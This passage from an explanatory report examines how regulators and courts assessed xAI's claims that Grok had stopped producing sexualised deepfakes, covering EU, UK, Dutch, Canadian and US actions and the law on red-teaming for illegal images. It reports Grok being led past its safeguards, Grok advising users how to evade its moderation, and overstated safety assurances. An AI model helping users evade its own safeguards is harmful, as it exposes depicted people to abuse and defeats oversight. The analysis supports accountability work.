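The word "demonstrably" gives providers a reason to measure miss rates, but the regulation sets no maximum rate and does not require zero. A forbidden image that appears every time a user repeats a simple request would be a reproducible outcome, but one that appears once in a million varied attempts would hardly be. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers may soon know more about what counts as adequate.

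The phrase "significant technical modification" will matter most for models with public weights. Retraining a model on a new collection of photographs looks significant. Changing a line of code to switch off a filter probably is not, and if so, a provider could not rely on such a filter alone. Loading an add-on that somebody else trained falls between these cases. It is also unclear what the rule covers, because the AI Act bans *systems* and does not treat a model on its own as a system. However, the recitals expressly mention open-source releases when discussing what corrective measures are reasonable.

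Complying with this ban and removing one person's likeness from a model are different tasks. A service could block every intimate image and still produce ordinary portraits of someone who had asked it to stop, without breaching the ban. Erasing one person from a model would do little to help a service comply, since the ban protects every identifiable person, including those whose photographs users upload.

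The European Union's definition of realism is also broader than a face-matching test. The face, voice or body must seem credible but need not fully match the real person's. An image with a real face on an invented body can therefore qualify, as can one with an imperfect face if the person is still identifiable.

The UK has approached the problem partly by criminalising what users do. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. In December 2025 the government also announced plans to outlaw the tools themselves through the Crime and Policing Bill, which has since become the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

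### Who may test for illegal images

A tester who checks whether a model can make illegal images may commit an offence if it produces one. The problem is most serious for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to create or possess in many countries even if nobody else sees it. The EU regulation allows for legitimate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) involving such material, but only where national law recognises a defence. A tester therefore has to check the law of the country where the work takes place.

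In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The proposal also covered checks for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. A tester needs to confirm the wording that Parliament passed and hold any authorisation it requires, because a government proposal is not a defence in court.

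For adult images, the EU ban applies to someone who uses a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. The recitals describe an exception for testers dealing with child abuse material, but they don't extend it to testers of adult images. Testers can avoid this problem by working with adults who have given explicit consent.

Testing whether a model can still depict someone rarely requires any of this, because every test of the five claims can use clothed portraits. The tester still handles personal data, including reference photographs and face embeddings, and needs a lawful basis under the GDPR. Clothed portraits do not show whether a filter stops nudity, however, so they cannot establish compliance with the ban.

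### Evidence for advertising claims

Consumer-protection law applies once a company uses a safeguard to sell its product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement, the amount of evidence needed depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts consider reasonable.

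A false claim that a model cannot depict someone can expose that person to sexual harassment, and generating a few hundred test images costs very little. Both are reasons to require real testing. If an advertisement says "independent tests show" or otherwise claims a particular level of proof, the company must have at least that level of proof.

Two FTC cases show how this works for AI products. In December 2024 the agency alleged that IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software, lacked adequate evidence for its claim that a photograph or video could not fool the software. In April 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put its accuracy on general content at 53%. The FTC said the company had trained the detector to work well only on academic writing. A developer who tested protection for three celebrities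 and advertised it for everyone would similarly be claiming more than the tests support.

European rules are similar. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. The UK's advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim.

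"Our model cannot depict you" is an objective claim that no set of tests can support. A company can support a claim limited to the results of stated tests with the records of those tests alone, provided that the rest of the advertisement does not suggest something broader. A company that makes no public claim about a person's likeness has nothing to substantiate under these rules, even if its model reliably depicts that person.

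## How regulators and courts have treated claims about Grok

In 2026, authorities in several countries had to decide how far to trust a statement by Elon Musk's company xAI that its chatbot, Grok, no longer produced sexualised pictures of real people. These cases concern the safeguards around a live service, not the erasure of one person from a model. They bear on part of the photo claim, because users mostly started from a photograph of somebody else. They are still the fullest record of authorities assessing a company's statement that depictions of real people had stopped.

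xAI developed Grok, and X Corp. runs the social network X. Both now belong to Musk's SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

### The first three weeks

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a chronology based partly on the companies' submissions. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok a new image model, Grok Imagine, that was better at preserving the face in an uploaded photograph. On 23 and 24 December, X added a button for editing pictures on the network, including other people's. Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of identifiable people, including children. The companies say they began investigating on 28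 December.

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok generated comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the Center examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had generated, and extrapolated to roughly 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction. The larger figure is much more precise because it rests on some 13,000 images, but it depends on what the researchers counted as sexualised.

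Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 8 January, xAI blocked requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people on the @Grok account, which replies publicly to posts on X. It also limited image generation through that account to paying users. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok.

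X announced on 14 January that the @Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" the next day but said its investigation would continue, to find out what had gone wrong and what X was doing about it. Its update does not mention any test of the new measures.

### What the companies said they had stopped

The companies made several statements during the year, and these differ in how much they promise.

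| Date (2026) | Audience | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | The public | Technical measures stop the @Grok account on X editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
| Mid-January | The public | xAI has restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal" |
| 9 March | Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit | A categorical denial that Grok can still generate sexualised pictures of people without their consent |
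| March | Canada's Privacy Commissioner | The measures cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half |
| 23 November | The public | Grok's protections "are designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people |

X's statement of 14 January named only one account, so a sexualised picture from the standalone Grok app would not have refuted it, although the person depicted would have been no better off. The mid-January wording depends on local law, so Grok could refuse a request in one country and accept it in another without contradicting xAI. The November statement describes the purpose of the protections, so it could be true however often they fail. Of the five statements, only the denial of 9 March was broad enough for one picture to refute.

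On 14 January, Musk posted that Grok, with adult content switched on, should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). This rule works only if the service can tell whether a realistic face belongs to a real person, which is difficult when the person isn't famous.

Despite the measures, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found that Grok was still making sexualised pictures of individuals on its own website and through Grok Imagine, Fortune (2026) reported in late January. xAI later told the Canadian Privacy Commissioner that it had extended the block to the standalone service on 14 January. If it had, either the block was missing some requests or its rule covered fewer kinds of picture than the researchers counted as sexualised.

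Ashley St. Clair, whom users had repeatedly depicted, told Fortune that provocative images of her were still appearing. She also described images that showed her being burned. A promise about revealing clothing would not cover those images, even if xAI kept it.

Reuters found in February that Grok still generated sexualised pictures of people, even when users warned it that the people had not consented. The warnings made the test more informative because the company could not attribute the pictures to a lack of information about consent.

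The measures had some effect. AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in over half of them. By 13 and 14 January, according to the Canadian report, the proportion in its sample was close to 10%. The restrictions of 8 January probably explain much of that fall, but the figure is a share of all the images Grok produced, not a miss rate. It would also fall if fewer users asked for such pictures, or if the users who still had access asked for other things.

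### What the UK regulators could investigate

On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it deals only with one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot generate pornography. If a chatbot makes a picture without searching the web, the Act generally applies only when the picture is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. For pornographic pictures, the duty is to check users' ages.

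Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled the pictures that @Grok posted in public threads. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone service, although the same company ran it with the same image model. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

In X's case, Ofcom had to decide whether the company had assessed the risks before changing its service, taken appropriate steps to stop people in the UK seeing illegal content, and removed such content quickly. It did not have to decide whether Grok could still make the pictures. X could have broken the first duty by launching the edit button without a new risk assessment, even if every later filter worked. It could also have met all three duties even if an occasional picture got through. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

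Unlike outside testers, Ofcom could legally require X to provide information and fine it for inaccurate answers. X's records of which image requests Grok refused and accepted could show how often the safeguards failed in ordinary use, which outside testers can't measure.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, opened a separate investigation on the same day into the development and deployment of Grok by X and xAI. The regulator is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The question about safeguards is much closer to the companies' claims than anything Ofcom could ask, and it also applies to the standalone service.

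### One video in Amsterdam

The European Commission opened proceedings against X in January, and Ireland's data protection regulator followed in February. Offlimits, which works against online sexual abuse, sent X and xAI a formal demand on 4 February. It thought regulators were moving too slowly and later took both companies to court, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*.

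At the hearing on 12 March, xAI's lawyers said that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January. They rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted sexualised pictures of people without their consent. Offlimits answered with a video it had made on 9 March, the same day the companies sent it their categorical denial. The video, made from a single uploaded photograph, showed a real person in a sexualised context, and Grok had not checked whether that person consented.

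The Amsterdam District Court considered whether there was reasonable doubt about the companies' claim that they had made such content impossible. It ruled on 26 March that the video raised such doubt. Because the dates matched, the companies could not say they had fixed the problem after Offlimits made the video.

Offlimits' video showed that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. The safeguards would be far better if Offlimits had needed 500 attempts than if it had needed one. The court did not need to know the number, because one example is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. If the companies had instead claimed that fewer than one such request in 1,000 succeeded, and had produced records of a proper test, the video alone could not have refuted that claim. The judge would then have faced the harder question of whether one in 1,000 was good enough for a service with many millions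 of users.

The companies also contradicted themselves about child sexual abuse material, as the court noted. They argued that Grok could no longer generate it, but also that nobody could technically give a 100% guarantee. The second position is more defensible, because no amount of testing can cover every input.

xAI argued that the users who typed the requests were liable. The court disagreed, because xAI designed and operates the model and is therefore in a position to prevent the pictures. The judge did give X credit for some of its work, as The Record reported, but found it unclear whether the changes were working.

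The order prohibits xAI from "generating and/or distributing sexual imagery" of people partly or wholly undressed without their explicit permission (quoted in Cyprus Mail, 2026). It protects people who live in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok is in breach. The penalty is €100,000 a day. The European Audiovisual Observatory says it is capped at €10 million, and PPC Land (2026) says the cap applies to each company separately.

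That wording allows no errors, so the companies face penalties for failures that they said they could not rule out. Offlimits (2026) also argues that the order has worldwide effect in practice. Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, so it can avoid undressing Dutch residents only by refusing to undress anyone. Any service that promises to protect only some people must likewise apply the rule to everyone if it can't recognise the people it protects.

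The companies had ten working days after receiving the judgment to confirm in writing how they had complied. A letter describing new safeguards would meet that requirement without showing how well the safeguards worked, so anyone who wanted to know would have to repeat Offlimits' test. The court decided the case in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, rather than after a full trial with expert evidence on the model.

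### Canada's demand for proof

The Canadian Privacy Commissioner opened his investigation on 15 January, the day after X's announcement, and published the findings on 11 June. His office based its conclusions about the safeguards on written submissions from the companies and on public sources. The report does not describe any test of Grok by the office.

Canadian privacy law requires valid consent for the use of personal information, and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The office found that the companies had met neither requirement. It treated a fake picture of an identifiable person as that person's information, whether or not anything in the picture was true. SpaceX, by contrast, argues in a British lawsuit brought by the lawmaker Jess Asato that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy.

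Like xAI's lawyers in Amsterdam, both companies argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. The office rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. It accepted that verifying the consent of everyone in every photograph might be impractical, and concluded that the companies therefore needed robust safeguards to prevent the pictures.

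Much of the report concerns what the companies had assessed before launch. X Corp. had carried out a privacy impact assessment, a formal study of risks to personal information, for an earlier image model called Aurora. It did not update that assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the new model's release. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, arguing that the account only gave users another way to reach existing features. The office disagreed because @Grok published its pictures to everyone who could see the thread. In its assessment, xAI had also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not considered that many users might attempt it at once.

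In its updated assessment, X Corp. cited the events of late December as evidence that its incident-handling procedure was effective. The office pointed out that the companies started that procedure on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce technical measures.

In March, X Corp. told the office that its measures had cut violations by about half. The office found this insufficient because half the violations remained and X Corp. had not given the original total. If that total were the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 3 million images in 11 days, half would still be about 136,000 a day. If it were a few hundred posts that X's moderators had confirmed, the number remaining would be small, but it would leave out the pictures they had missed.

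The statement also seems to conflict with one the companies made in the Netherlands the same month, when they categorically denied to Offlimits that Grok could still produce such content. Both could be accurate if the Canadian figure described an earlier period, such as the first weeks of January, but the office's report does not give the dates.

For the standalone service, xAI supplied no figures on effectiveness. It told the office that it could not reliably estimate how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes the service had produced. X Corp. reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada. This figure counts only successful complaints, and most people depicted in images may never see them.

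The office made five recommendations. The companies should:

- suspend Grok Imagine until they could demonstrate that their safeguards were sufficient
- set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with new products
- provide an annual audit by an independent third party, with statistics on how well the safeguards work
- document regular monitoring for pictures that get past the safeguards
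- report on planned improvements, including clearer warnings to users and more evaluation before release

They refused to suspend the tool but accepted the other four. They promised quarterly reports with statistics and supporting evidence, and described new safeguards, including better detection of requests to remove or alter clothing.

The office acknowledged these changes but would not treat the complaint as resolved, because the companies had not demonstrated that the safeguards worked. It emphasised the future tense in the companies' statement that the safeguards "will improve" their ability to detect problems. The office had no proof that the safeguards were failing in June, but it expected the companies to show that they worked, much as the EDPB expects a developer to support its own claim that a model is anonymous.

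Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, could not enforce any of this. "I can't force them to do it," he said of the suspension, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). His office has asked for the power to impose fines and make binding orders. The Amsterdam court had that kind of power but much less evidence of how the safeguards had developed.

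The independent audits could be the most useful result of the Canadian case. If the auditors publish how many forbidden requests they made, how they chose them and how many succeeded on each version of Grok, outsiders can compare the filters' miss rate with the companies' assurances. An audit that only confirms that filters exist would add little to what the companies have already said.

### The American lawsuits

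In January, 35 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to xAI. The North Carolina Department of Justice said the new measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. The attorneys general still asked how xAI would ensure that Grok was "no longer capable of producing nonconsensual sexual images". No finite set of tests could establish that in the literal sense. A company could answer a weaker question by giving a measured miss rate and a plan to repeat the measurement after each update.

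The letter (the Washington State Attorney General's Office lists its signatories) also asked xAI to let X users control whether Grok can edit their content. That would be much easier to check, because a tester could block editing and see whether Grok refused to edit the account's pictures. The setting might not stop someone from saving a photograph and uploading it again, so testers would need to test copies separately.

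Virginia and Oregon, which had signed the letter, filed the first state lawsuits over the pictures on 23 November. The city of Baltimore had already sued in March. Baltimore alleged that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and that they deliberately concealed risks. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, as saying of xAI and X's assurances to consumers, "That was false." The Virginia Attorney General's Office (2026) says the companies misled the millions of Virginians with X accounts, a group that includes both Grok users and people whose photographs others could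 edit.

Oregon similarly alleges that the companies gave misleading assurances, citing X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. It also alleges that they failed to disclose known defects and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. That last allegation could succeed even if the court found none of the companies' statements misleading.

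According to Oregon, Grok lacked industry-standard protections, including adequate attempts to break its safeguards before release, filters on prompts and generated images, independent evaluations, and monitoring of how people got past the safeguards. xAI had told the Canadian Privacy Commissioner that it already filtered prompts and outputs before the December reports. The two accounts may not conflict, since Oregon's complaint is about whether the protections were adequate. Settling that would require evidence of how often the filters worked in December, not just that they existed.

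Virginia's investigators tested Grok themselves and found that it moderated images inconsistently and would advise users on how to avoid its moderation, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. A filter that works well against users who give up after a refusal might work much worse against users who follow this advice.

Some of the other evidence is harder to interpret. Oregon points out that xAI and X Corp. sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US national reporting centre in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. The increase probably reflects both more abuse and more searching by the companies after the scandal broke, since they say they began searching for such content in late December.

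SpaceX's AI division replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said that people who made them had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked hard to get round the safeguards. The company also said that it promptly tightened the protections, uses classifiers to screen every prompt and output, and continues to test and adjust them. Silverman's lengthy account of the reply includes no miss rate. Classifiers can screen every output and still miss some forbidden ones, as OpenAI's published figures for its own image checks show.

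The company's point about deliberate misuse has some merit. A safeguard that only a skilled and persistent attacker can defeat still protects people from casual harassment, and a court might reasonably judge it differently from one that fails on simple requests. The company will struggle to use that defence for pictures that took little effort, such as those Reuters obtained while stating that the subjects had not consented.

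A consumer-protection court will also need to match each assurance to the date xAI gave it. A filter that xAI introduced in January cannot make a statement from December true. Because the model and its filters may have changed between January and November, a failure in November does not prove that an assurance in January was false. Dated tests of a named version of Grok and the company's own logs would help both sides.

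Virginia wants restitution for consumers, the return of any gains and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon law allows up to $25,000, and the state has asked the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic as a separate violation. Both states also want court orders to stop the alleged violations. The wording of those orders may matter more than the penalties. An order to stop making misleading statements would still let the companies offer weak safeguards if they described them accurately. An order to prevent the pictures would leave open whether a single picture counts as a breach.

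The allegations in both cases were still unresolved on 2 December, according to Popular AI. SpaceX also faces more than a dozen lawsuits from people who say Grok generated sexual images of them, and it is suing at least two people it accuses of misusing Grok.
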